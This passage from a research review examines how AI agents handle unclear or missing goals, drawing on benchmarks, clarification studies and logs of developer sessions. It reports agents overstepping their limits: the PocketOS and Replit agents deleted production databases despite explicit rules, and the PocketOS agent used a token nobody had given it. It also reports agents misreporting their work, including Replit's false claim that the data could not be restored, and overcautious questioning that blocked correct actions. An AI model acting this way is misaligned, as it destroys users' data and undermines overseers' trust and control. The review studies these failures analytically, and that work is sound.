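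The comparison may be a little unfair to the agents. Potential damage had only two levels, so the contrast was weaker than for the target. The averages also combine vague instructions with clear ones, which agents are right to act on even in production.

Even when the instruction named the exact target, 31.4% of the runs that acted went beyond the necessary scope, so unclear goals don't explain every fault. Scope faults were most common in tasks that changed shared systems, where one setting can affect many services. They occurred in 77.2% of runs on infrastructure and 59.8% on deployment and traffic control, but in at most 37.6% of runs in any other group of tasks.

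Agents asked for clarification more often as the target became vaguer, but not always as the action became vaguer. Claude Code asked 30.2% of the time when the action was clearest, 63.1% at the third level of vagueness, and 49.6% at the vaguest level. Ji and colleagues suggest that a missing target is easier to ask about because the agent can see the candidates and ask which one the person means.

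Asking more questions did not always reduce mistakes. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions three times as often in the Codex harness as in OpenCode, but its fault rate was almost the same and it had fewer safe successes in the Codex harness. The extra caution seems to have prevented correct actions rather than wrong ones.

### What answers are worth

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how agents perform when someone answers their questions. They created 285 incomplete instructions by removing one or two details from tasks in three existing benchmarks. In half of the test, agents had a tool for questioning a simulated user, a language model that knew the missing details and answered only questions about them.

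The results below are for 100 instructions from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark in which agents combine several software tools. A task counted as solved if at least one of the agent's three attempts succeeded.

| Model | Full instruction | Details missing | With questions | Runs with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
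| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

Three of the models scored 100% with the full instructions because Pu and colleagues kept only tasks that all three could solve. Their drop to between 39% and 47% therefore reflects the missing details rather than a lack of skill. By asking questions, most models recovered more than half of the loss, but none regained its original score.

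The average gains were smaller on the other two benchmarks, from 30% to 37% for office tasks and from 73% to 79% for software repair. Gains varied widely between models. In software repair, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs and gained 22 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and gained nothing.

Another language model reviewed the agents' questions and judged that GPT-5.2 had asked unnecessary ones in 38% of the runs in which it asked any. Across all models, the reviewer judged that agents had asked too little in 26% of runs with questions, and in 48% of those that failed. An agent that asks about one missing detail but overlooks another can still fail after getting a correct answer.

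### What questions cost

Pu and colleagues also varied how the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the user's availability. In one version, the user was sitting beside the model, waiting to answer. In another, the user was a busy executive whom the model should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure.

| Description of the user | Questions in 300 runs | Gain in intermediate checks passed |
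|---|---|---|
| Busy executive | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Busy but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |

The agent's questions became less useful as it asked more. The first 124 questions added about 0.13 points each, but going from 186 to 266 added about 0.03 points per question. These figures are approximate because they come from comparing separate sets of runs. The decline fits the earlier stopping rule, under which an agent stops asking once no question would help enough to justify asking it.

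The agent also distinguished to some extent between details that mattered and those that didn't. It asked 0.99 questions per run when a vital detail was missing and the user was waiting, and 0.22 when agents could usually infer the detail and the user was busy. However, Pu and colleagues did not assign a value to the user's time, so the results don't establish which of the four strategies was best.

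### Separating an unclear request from a hard task

An agent may report low confidence because the task is difficult or because the request is unclear. Asking the user a question helps with an unclear request, but often not with a difficult task. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, therefore prompts the agent at each step to score both its confidence that the next action will help and its request uncertainty, which ranges from 0 (fully specified) to 1 (critical details missing). If request uncertainty is 0.5 or more, the agent has to ask the user for clarification.

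Matsnev tested the method with five models on online shopping and simulated household tasks, after removing details from half of them. A request to put a mug in a particular place might become "put a mug somewhere". The main measure was the F1 score,

F1 = 2PR / (P + R),

where P is the share of the agent's questions that concerned unclear tasks, counting one question per task, and R is the share of unclear tasks on which it asked. On household tasks, the average F1 score was 73% higher than with a single confidence number.

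The improvement is less impressive when compared with an agent that always asks. Half of the tasks were unclear, so that agent would have a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.67. Matsnev's method had an average F1 score of 0.68 on household tasks and 0.46 on shopping. Accuracy is a better measure here because it also gives credit for not asking when the request is clear. Always asking would be right 50% of the time, while the method was right 68% of the time on household tasks and 49% on shopping. The method could therefore recognise unclear requests in household tasks but not in shopping.

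The best threshold also varied by model. When the threshold rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the share of unclear household tasks on which GPT-5.1 asked a question fell from 48% to under 4%, while DeepSeek V3.2 became more accurate. Average task success was slightly lower with the two numbers than with one (27.0% versus 28.6%). Matsnev attributes this to the more demanding prompt, but with about 2,500 runs per method, the difference could also be due to chance.

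An agent can be uncertain about a request even when the value of information from asking about it is low. For example, someone who says "put a mug somewhere" may not care where it goes, in which case asking would gain nothing.

Training may work better than prompting for getting models to ask useful clarifying questions. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. They trained a small model with two rewards. One depended on how much the user's reply raised the probability a separate model assigned to the correct answer, and the other on whether the query was ambiguous. The trained model outperformed the strongest existing method on three question-answering benchmarks, even though that method used a larger model. The tests did not involve actions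 such as deleting files, where a wrong guess can do much more harm.

### Translating instructions into formal goals

Some systems use a language model only to translate an instruction into a formal goal, usually written in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), and leave the planning to conventional software. A planner can guarantee that its plan achieves the formal goal, but not that the language model translated the instruction correctly.

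Models translate short, clear goals well. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, collected 90 goals from their company's employees, mostly for testing video games or for standard planning problems. Only half of the goals could be expressed with the available facts and objects. Six models from 2025 gave the correct response 92% to 96% of the time.

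The six models' most common mistake was writing a formal goal for a request that no formal goal could express, which they did 18 times in total. They wrongly rejected a usable goal only nine times. An earlier version of the prompt produced many more invented goals, which Balyo and colleagues reduced by adding a list of reasons a goal might be impossible to express, including ambiguity. Experts checked the translations of expressible goals against the person's words, so the test could not detect a condition the person had left out.

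Translating a whole planning problem, including its objects and starting state, is harder. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, gave GPT-4.1 mini up to three attempts at each problem. They accepted a file if it was valid, a planner found a working plan, and a language model judged the file faithful to the description. On one set of standard problems, 58.3% of the files passed these checks but only 41.7% were equivalent to the correct version. On problems involving time or quantities, 73.3% passed but only 6.7% were equivalent.

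Some of the mismatches were probably harmless, because there can be several good ways to write the same problem. To check the critic, Rosa and colleagues read 24 outputs themselves and judged whether each matched its description. They agreed with the critic on 13, and found that it had wrongly accepted three of 12 outputs and wrongly rejected eight of the other 12. Many outputs from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also passed the checks, while the number matching the reference varied more.

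A translator can also keep several meanings instead of choosing one. *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a method that returns a set of formulas when the grammar of a sentence allows several readings, and a single formula otherwise. An agent could use the set as its list of possible goals and ask the person to choose. The evidence so far comes from case studies, and the method can only recover meanings present in the sentence.

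### Will better models infer what people mean?

Some expect the problem to shrink as models improve, because people constantly infer each other's intentions from short instructions. Others argue that no level of skill can recover information that isn't there. Two examples from Pu and colleagues show that both can be true. In one, the instruction no longer tells the agent to calculate each employee's total earnings, but it still asks for a spreadsheet with a "Total Earnings" column and names the attendance and salary files, so a good agent can work out what to do. In the other, the instruction still says to change the background colour of some cells but no longer specifies #87CEEB, a sky blue, and nothing else in it points to that shade.

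If an agent has to choose one goal without asking, its chance of being right can't exceed the probability of the most likely goal, given everything it can observe. If five branches fit the description equally well, that limit is 20% for any agent. A better model may find more evidence or use its evidence better, but it can't exceed the limit on the same evidence.

Models have not always reached that limit. Pu and colleagues labelled 31 of the software repair instructions as missing a detail that agents needed to succeed. Without asking for the detail, GPT-5.2 solved none of these tasks, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of them in at least one of three attempts. In many of the tasks, the missing detail must therefore have been somewhere in the code or unnecessary. A label based on some agents' failures doesn't prove that the detail is impossible to infer.

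AM-Bench gives less support to the optimistic view. The two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success rates with full instructions but the lowest averages with the weaker ones. This doesn't cleanly measure how well agents infer goals, since an agent that declines to guess scores no better than one that guesses wrong. The repeated runs are more informative. With a missing goal, agents succeeded at least once in three attempts in 23.8% of cases, but all three times in only 3.4%. With the full instruction, the figures were 85.0% and 67.0%. An agent that had worked out the goal should usually succeed again, so many of the successes with a missing goal look like lucky guesses.

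The most direct test would give several generations of models the same unclear instructions and someone to answer their questions. None of these studies did that, nor did the earlier study in which models had to name a person's hidden goals. Until one does, it is safer to expect progress on details that an agent could find in its surroundings than on choices that exist only in the person's head. Access to past work could let an agent find some of those choices. For example, an agent that formatted last month's spreadsheet for the same person could look up the shade of blue.

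## Incidents and usage records from deployed systems

In the controlled tests, researchers knew the correct outcome and changed only the instruction. When an agent does damage in real use, someone has to work out afterwards whether its goal was at fault. One way is to ask whether the damage would still have happened if the agent had received a correct and complete goal and everything else had stayed the same. In several well-known incidents, it probably would have.

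### PocketOS: deleting live data to fix a test system

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, its founder, Jer Crane, describes how a coding agent deleted the company's live database on 24 April 2026. The agent was Cursor, a programming tool, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing changes, when it found that a login credential didn't match. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud host, though nobody had asked it to delete anything.

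To do this, the agent looked for an access token and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane's team had created the token to manage web addresses, but it also allowed its holder to delete data. Railway's system carried out the command at once. Within nine seconds, it had deleted the volume, which held both the live database and its backups.

The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane restored a three-month-old backup and spent the day helping the companies rebuild their records from payments, calendars and emails. He published his account before anyone knew whether Railway could recover the rest. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway reports in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the customer has all its data back, so the lasting loss was much smaller than Crane feared.

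Ji and colleagues blame the instruction for not enforcing the limit to staging. The first-hand accounts offer little support for this. In the explanation Crane published, the agent wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, an instruction to change only staging would not have stopped it, because it believed it was already doing that. The robot that dirtied a rug had the same problem.

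A ban on deleting any storage volume might have worked, since the agent knew it was deleting one. It already had a similar rule against running destructive commands in git, a version control tool, unless the user explicitly requested them. That rule did not literally cover storage volumes, but anyone who understood its purpose would have applied it to them.

Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion whatever the agent believed. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions, while Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed but Railway's website didn't make the choice obvious. A delay before the deletion became permanent would also have helped. People who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but programs that deleted one through its API did not. Railway has since added the same delay to the API.

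### Replit: a clear instruction not followed

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was testing a Replit agent that builds applications from requests in ordinary language. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was meant to prevent any changes to live systems, and despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval.

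It isn't clear what the agent took its goal to be. When Lemkin questioned it, it wrote that it had panicked after some database queries returned nothing. But a language model's later explanation of its actions is a plausible story that may not describe what caused them. The same is true of the PocketOS agent's explanation. Replit's agent also wrongly told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, which he recovered himself. The Stack points out that Replit's documentation said a rollback would undo database changes, but according to SaaStr, the agent had no access to it. Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work, as heise online reported in *Artificial intelligence*.

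The Replit agent's deletion of live data is a poor example of a misspecified goal, because the agent already had an instruction that should have stopped it. The system's design made the error much more damaging. heise online reports that Replit used one database for previews, testing and live operation. With separate databases, the agent would probably have deleted only test data. Users also had no way to discuss a plan with the agent without giving it the power to act. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised to change both.

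### Smaller cases in which the request was unclear

The best examples of unclear goals come from less dramatic incidents. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives several, adapted from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent issued a command to delete all the branches on a shared server that matched a pattern, but the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer. In another, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else.

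A more precise request would probably have prevented both. The user could have said which computer the branches were on, or given the job's ID. A question from the agent would also have worked, and the user could have answered it in a few seconds. Vague targets of this kind caused the most wrong deletions in UnderSpecBench.

Anthropic attributes the branch deletion to overeager behaviour, in which an agent understands the user's goal but does more than the user would approve of. It distinguishes this from an honest mistake, in which the agent misjudges what an action will affect. The two can occur together, as when the PocketOS agent overeagerly searched for a token nobody had given it for the task and apparently misjudged what it would delete.

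### Cruise: the wrong response to a collision

In October 2023, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and knocked her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which braked but also hit her. The taxi's software misclassified the crash as a side impact and carried out its preset response of pulling over out of traffic. The woman was underneath the taxi, which dragged her about 6 metres.

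Pulling over is a sensible goal after a minor bump. The software set that goal based on a mistaken assessment of what had happened, so an error in perception led to the wrong goal. A better rule, such as "pull over unless someone is under the car", would not have been enough on its own, because the software would still have had to detect the person.

Treating the type of collision as uncertain might have helped. Suppose that moving with a person underneath is 10,000 times as bad as stopping in the road. The car should then pull over only if the probability that someone is underneath is below 1 in 10,000. Software that keeps only the most likely explanation of a crash cannot apply this rule, because it treats a 60% chance of a side impact the same as a 99.999% chance.

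### Why incidents don't give a failure rate

These cases show that a failure is possible and sometimes how it happened, but not how often. Nobody counted the agents that encountered a mismatched credential that week and fixed it harmlessly or stopped to ask. The reported cases are also unrepresentative, because people have more reason to report serious failures. Lemkin and Crane both posted publicly about large losses, but someone who deletes the wrong branch and restores it a minute later has little reason to tell anyone.

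Uneventful cases can hide the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 agents each delete the branch they guess a user means by "the old one", with an 80% chance of being right. About 200 will delete the wrong branch, and if one in 20 of those deletions destroys something nobody can restore, there will be about ten serious losses. A list of incidents would contain at most those ten, although all 1,000 agents took the same risk. The correct deletions would look like evidence of reliability, even though they depended on luck.

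### What developers complain about

Records of ordinary sessions can supply some of the missing cases. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions from developers who had made their logs public. A language model searched for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to its work, and a second pass removed those that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two reviewers checked a sample of 200 and judged 93% genuine.

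The table shows how often each problem occurred overall, with code-editor agents, and with command-line agents. An episode could involve more than one problem.

| Problem | All episodes | Code editor | Command line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit constraint | 38.3% | 32.3% | 49.5% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% | 28.4% | 24.3% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% | 20.4% | 26.7% |
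| Wrote faulty code | 17.8% | 22.9% | 8.5% |
| Misdiagnosed a technical problem | 11.6% | 12.8% | 9.3% |
| Went beyond the request | 10.2% | 11.5% | 7.8% |
| Ran a command incorrectly | 2.9% | 2.1% | 4.3% |

In 44% of the misread requests, or about 12% of all episodes, the developer had left out something important. For example, one developer asked for pagination and wanted separate pages, but the agent made a single page that loaded more items as the user scrolled. Agents also sometimes treated a question about the code as permission to change it.

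Tang and colleagues attribute 36.5% of episodes to agents failing to follow a clear instruction, and 15.4% to an ambiguous or incomplete one. The true difference may be smaller, because developers are more likely to object when an agent breaks a rule they have just written. The study counts only problems that developers mentioned in the chat, so it misses those they fixed without comment or never noticed. The causes are also hard to label. The language model's labels matched the experts' in 72% of a sample, and it could not determine a cause in 27% of all episodes.

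### How much damage the sessions record

In about 90% of the episodes, developers lost only effort and trust. Another 8.4% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and only 11 episodes, about one in every 1,900 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In most of the 11, the agent exceeded its explicit authority, for example by finalising a software release without confirmation or by deleting unsaved work. This figure is rough because the model's severity labels matched the experts' in just 64% of the sample.

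The low rate of damage also depended on people watching the agents. Of the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution, 91% ended with the agent fixing the problem after the developer objected, and in 3% the agent corrected itself. The 3% figure is low partly because the way Tang and colleagues chose episodes usually excluded mistakes that the agent caught before the developer replied. Even so, an agent working unsupervised would not get the objections that led to most of these fixes.

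A session was more likely to contain a problem if the previous session on the same project had at least one (52%, compared with 34% if it had none). Some projects may be harder, or the agent may repeatedly lack the same context. An average failure rate would therefore be too low for some projects and too high for others.

The number of problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026. Part of the fall may come from the growing share of command-line sessions, which had fewer problems per message. The share of problems that involved a misread request showed no clear trend in either setting. These records therefore don't suggest that agents improved faster at understanding requests than at other things.

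### How often agents ask and people interrupt

Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-chat*, studied almost 18,000 coding sessions with more than 229,000 user prompts. Over a quarter of Tang and colleagues' sessions came from an earlier release of this data, so the two studies are not independent. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, where a turn is one user prompt and the agent's response. Users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns and pushed back after about 46% of prompts.

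This pushback includes reports of ordinary bugs, so it doesn't measure how often agents misunderstood a goal. A session with pushback can also end well. A language model rated the success of each session from 0 to 100, and 87.5% of sessions scored at least 50. Many developers seem to state part of what they want, look at what the agent produces and correct it. Sessions that mainly involved a person changing their mind about the goal made up only 4.6% of those in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and 8.0% of the others.

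In Anthropic's own records, described in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Baumann and colleagues found far fewer of these stops, but do not explain the difference. The users may differ, since the Baumann data covers only open-source developers who agreed to publish their sessions, or the two studies may define a question differently.

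| Why Claude Code stopped | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To request missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Neither study shows whether agents ask often enough, because neither counted how many requests were unclear. Asking in 3% of turns is too often if only 2% of requests need a question, but if 20% need one, agents usually guess when they should ask. AM-Bench avoided this problem because its researchers made the instructions unclear themselves.

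Anthropic found that newer users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it for 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users still monitor the agent but step in only when necessary. This kind of supervision can correct an agent that spends ten minutes on the wrong feature, but it is unlikely to stop one that deletes a database in nine seconds.

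In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, Claude classified only 0.8% as irreversible (for example, sending an email to a customer). But agents can take many actions, and if irreversible actions were spread evenly, an agent that took 500 actions would average four irreversible ones.

### Approving without reading

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the requests switched off. The high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would still approve 99.9% of requests.

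Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands when these came early in a session, but about 5% when they came after 50 or more other requests. Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it used the study to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. But the decline during a session is worrying for real use, where people may see hundreds of safe commands before a dangerous one.

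Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan describes what the agent intends to do, so a person can compare it with what they wanted. A single command may reveal very little. The command that deleted PocketOS's data identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits and did not contain the word "production", so a reviewer would have had to know which volume the string referred to. Some people probably reject a plan because seeing it helps them decide what they want, so not every rejection means the agent misunderstood them.

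### Written rules for unclear requests

Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. The company has also published the rules that the automatic check in Claude Code uses to interpret what a user has authorised. Under these rules, anything the agent chose to do on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an instruction to make changes.

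The check does not apply to edits within the user's own project, which people can review and undo later. This fits the earlier point that an agent can reasonably act on a guess when a mistake would do little harm.

Rules help only if the agent follows them. The PocketOS agent deleted the database despite a rule against destructive commands, which it quoted afterwards. Crane concludes that instructions to a model are only advice, and that access tokens and deletion commands should enforce the limits. Such limits would protect a database from an agent that misunderstands its task, but they would not have helped the developer who asked for pagination, because that agent was allowed to edit the page and built the wrong kind of pagination.

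## Reliability measures, runtime monitoring and safety standards

The agent that built the wrong kind of pagination could have passed every test of whether its page worked. Such tests are a form of verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether the specification describes what people need. A proof that a plan reaches the stated goal is also verification, so it holds even if the goal is wrong.

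### Why a better planner barely helps

Suppose the stated goal matches the intended one in 90% of jobs, and the planner achieves its stated goal 99.9% of the time. If no job with a wrong goal turns out well by luck, the rate of intended success is

0.9 × 0.999 = 89.9%.

Cutting the planner's failures from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 raises the rate at which the agent achieves the intended goal by only 0.08 percentage points. Cutting the share of wrong goals from 10% to 5% raises it by 5 points, about 60 times as much. But a team that measures success against the stated goal would see only the first improvement.

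Some jobs with a wrong goal turn out well by luck, which makes the total look better. If three in ten did, intended success would be 92.9%. The extra 3 percentage points depend on the setting, however, and may disappear, for example, in a kitchen with more than one tin of tea.

### What repeated runs can reveal

Most recent frameworks for measuring the reliability of language-model agents run each task several times. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, researchers can estimate its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts, called pass@k, and its chance of succeeding every time, called pass^k:

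pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With three successes in five runs, pass@2 is 90% and pass^2 is 30%. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), a high pass@k beside a low single-run score points to solutions that the agent can find but doesn't find consistently.

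The gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time can be large. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on each task in OSWorld, a set of desktop computer tasks. The agent succeeded at least once on about 78% of the tasks and all ten times on about 36%.

Repeated runs can expose an agent that guesses at its goal. Suppose an instruction has two readings, one of them correct, and the agent picks between them with equal probability and carries out its choice perfectly. The chance that at least one of ten runs succeeds (pass@10) is then 99.9%, and the chance that all ten succeed (pass^10) is 0.1%. AM-Bench showed a milder version of this pattern when the goal was missing. But if the agent always picks the wrong reading, both measures are zero, as they would be for an agent that lacked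 the skill.

To find out how much unclear instructions contribute, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to make the success criteria explicit. In a separate test, they let agents retry a failed task up to five times, either with no explanation or with feedback from a simulated user. The table shows how often agents succeeded in all three runs.

| Model | Original | Clarified | Retries, no explanation | Retries with feedback |
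|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Clearer instructions helped GPT-5 about as much as several extra attempts did. Kimi gained little from them but a lot from feedback, which fits the researchers' point that some ambiguities appear only once the agent is working. Removing randomness from models' word choice was less dependable, making two smaller models more consistent but a third one less consistent.

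Real users probably could not produce gains this large. The clarified instructions were based on the scripts that graded the tasks, and the simulated user could also see the grading results. A real user may not know the success criteria in advance or notice every failure.

### When the test has the wrong goal

All these measures need a test of whether a run succeeded. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) uses a goal verifier, a function that compares the first and last states and returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the verifier accepts any cup of tea, a robot that always uses the poor leaves gets a perfect score on every measure of repeated success.

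An agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. In τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle customer service requests, earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous specifications. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents were more accurate on the other 26 tasks than on the full set, and that their confidence matched their success more closely.

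Their own score for consistent outcomes is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²,

where p is the share of runs that succeed. It is 1 when p is either 0 or 1, which is why an agent with a fixed wrong goal can get full marks. They also rephrased each instruction five ways without changing its meaning. This tests whether an agent takes the same goal from different words, but not whether it takes the right one.

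Rabanser and colleagues applied their measures to 15 models released in the 24 months up to mid-2026. Overall reliability improved only slightly, although accuracy rose considerably. Recent models' confidence was closer to their average success rate, but on one of the two benchmarks it was no better at distinguishing their successes from their failures. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while pursuing goals its user did not intend.

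In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a stated range of operating conditions, and evidence, which engineers must renew whenever the model, prompt or tools change. This makes it easier to treat a wrong goal as a failure, because a team could define failure as "the requester didn't get what they wanted". The team would still have to find out what the requester wanted, which is much harder to automate than checking the final state.

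Pan and colleagues also count it as reliable behaviour when an agent recognises that its reasoning is incomplete and abstains or passes the job to a person. This rewards caution, but a single reliability score can then hide how little work the agent completes. An agent that rightly abstains from half of its jobs and gets 95% of the rest right would be 97.5% reliable but would complete only 47.5% of the work. A useful report would give both numbers.

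### What a monitor notices

Tests before deployment can't cover every situation, so many agents monitor themselves while they work. Such an agent predicts what should be true at each step and raises an alarm when its observations don't match. *Is Everything Going According to Plan?* (Muñoz-Avila, Dannenhauer and Reifsnyder, 2019) classifies these predictions, called expectations, by what they cover.

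- **Immediate expectations** cover the effects of the last action and the preconditions of the next.
- **State expectations** cover every fact in the predicted state.
- **Informed expectations** cover only the combined effects of the agent's actions so far.
- **Regression expectations** cover only what the rest of the plan needs in order to reach the goal.

An agent calculates regression expectations by working backwards from the goal. It removes the facts that the last action will make true, adds that action's preconditions, and repeats this for each earlier action. If the goal is "the kit is in Room 4" and the last action is to put the kit down, the robot must be in Room 4 and holding the kit just before it acts.

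The next table applies these definitions to a robot that picks up a first-aid kit, walks to Room 4 and puts the kit down. It shows which expectations would raise an alarm, assuming the robot can sense the change.

| What happens | Immediate | State | Informed | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The kit falls on the way | Only at the last step | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A door off the route closes | No | Yes | No | No |
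| The injured man leaves Room 4 | No | If the model includes him | No | No |
| The robot locks Room 4, as planned | No | No | No | No |
| The person said Room 4 but meant Room 6 | No | No | No | No |

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues note that all of these except immediate expectations guarantee that the agent's goals hold when it finishes. This guarantee covers only the goals as stated. The expectations come from the agent's plan and model, so an outcome the agent planned never counts as a surprise, even if the person who gave the order would strongly object to it.

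Only state expectations could reveal that the man has left, but they also produce the most unnecessary alarms and require the most sensing. In experiments that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues summarise, agents with informed expectations put less effort into sensing and still achieved all their goals. These agents save effort by ignoring facts that don't affect the plan, but the ignored facts can include those that show the goal is out of date.

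Metacognitive expectations are another type, and they cover the agent's own reasoning. For example, when a car stops sooner than predicted, the agent should be able to explain why. If it can't, its model may be wrong, and it starts a diagnosis. This can reveal a faulty model of the brakes but not a wrong destination, which would give the agent nothing to explain.

To notice a wrong goal, an agent needs an expectation that does not come from its plan. For example, a robot delivering a kit might expect the recipient to take it. If the recipient pushes it away, or nobody is there, the robot has evidence that its goal may be wrong. This evidence comes only after the delivery, which is soon enough to correct a delivery to the wrong room but would be too late if the action had been deleting a database.

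### Agents that change their goals

When a monitor raises an alarm, most planners search for another way to reach the same goal. Goal reasoning lets the agent drop the goal, postpone it or create a new one. In *Goal Reasoning as Multilevel Planning*, Paredes and Ruml describe the usual cycle, in which the agent detects a mismatch, tries to explain it, generates goals that suit the explanation, and chooses which to pursue.

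Bobrow, Brinn, Burstein and Laddaga give an example in a 2013 collection of workshop papers edited by Aha and two colleagues. A simulated car following a route through a city loses its grip while turning on a patch of ice. An ordinary controller detects that the car is not turning enough, turns the wheel further and crashes into a building. The goal-reasoning controller suspends the route and prioritizes two safety goals, regaining control and avoiding a crash. It steers in the direction the car is moving, brakes, misses the turn and stops safely beyond the ice. Then it plans a new route. It also records ice as a hazard, so it drives around the next patch.

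This demonstration covered one scenario. Paredes and Ruml summarise broader tests by Klenk, Molineaux and Aha in a strategy game and a naval training simulator, where important facts were hidden from the agent. The agent with goal reasoning did better than both an agent that planned once and one that kept replanning for its original goal.

Paredes and Ruml doubt that this requires a separate goal-reasoning component. They built a small grid world in which a harvester earns 50 points for each delivery of food and loses 1 point per move and 10 for meeting an enemy. Their planner generates up to ten complete versions of the partly hidden map, finds the best plan in each, and takes the action with the best average result. Without explicit goal reasoning, the harvester switched to nearer food when it found some, travelled with a defender before it had seen an enemy, and gave up on food it could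 not reach.

The evidence is thin because the first and last behaviours were each tested on one map and the other on ten, and no goal-reasoning agent was tested on the same maps. Still, it shows that an ordinary planner can change its immediate target if it has a score to maximise. As in Tileworld, that score was correct and never changed. If the score rewarded food when the person wanted timber, the planner would not help. A goal-reasoning agent would have the same problem unless timber was among the goals it could generate.

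An agent that can change its goals is also harder to predict. Rabanser and colleagues point out that variation is a liability in safety-critical industries, and the US aviation regulator requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. A robot with five possible goals has 20 possible switches from one to another, and engineers have to check when each could happen. If the robot can invent new goals, engineers can't list all the possible switches in advance.

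As a compromise, the agent can be allowed to switch only to a few goals that engineers have approved in advance, as in the example of the car on the ice. It can then drop a bad goal without being free to adopt an unapproved one. But it still has to recognise the situation correctly, as the Cruise crash showed. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues describe deciding when a mismatch needs no new goal as an open problem.

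### Changed goals as a kind of novelty

In *Challenges, evaluation and opportunities for open-world learning*, Kejriwal, Kildebeck and colleagues argue that agents in an open world should detect, characterise and adapt to unexpected changes, and ideally get better at handling them. In principle, such changes include new or altered goals.

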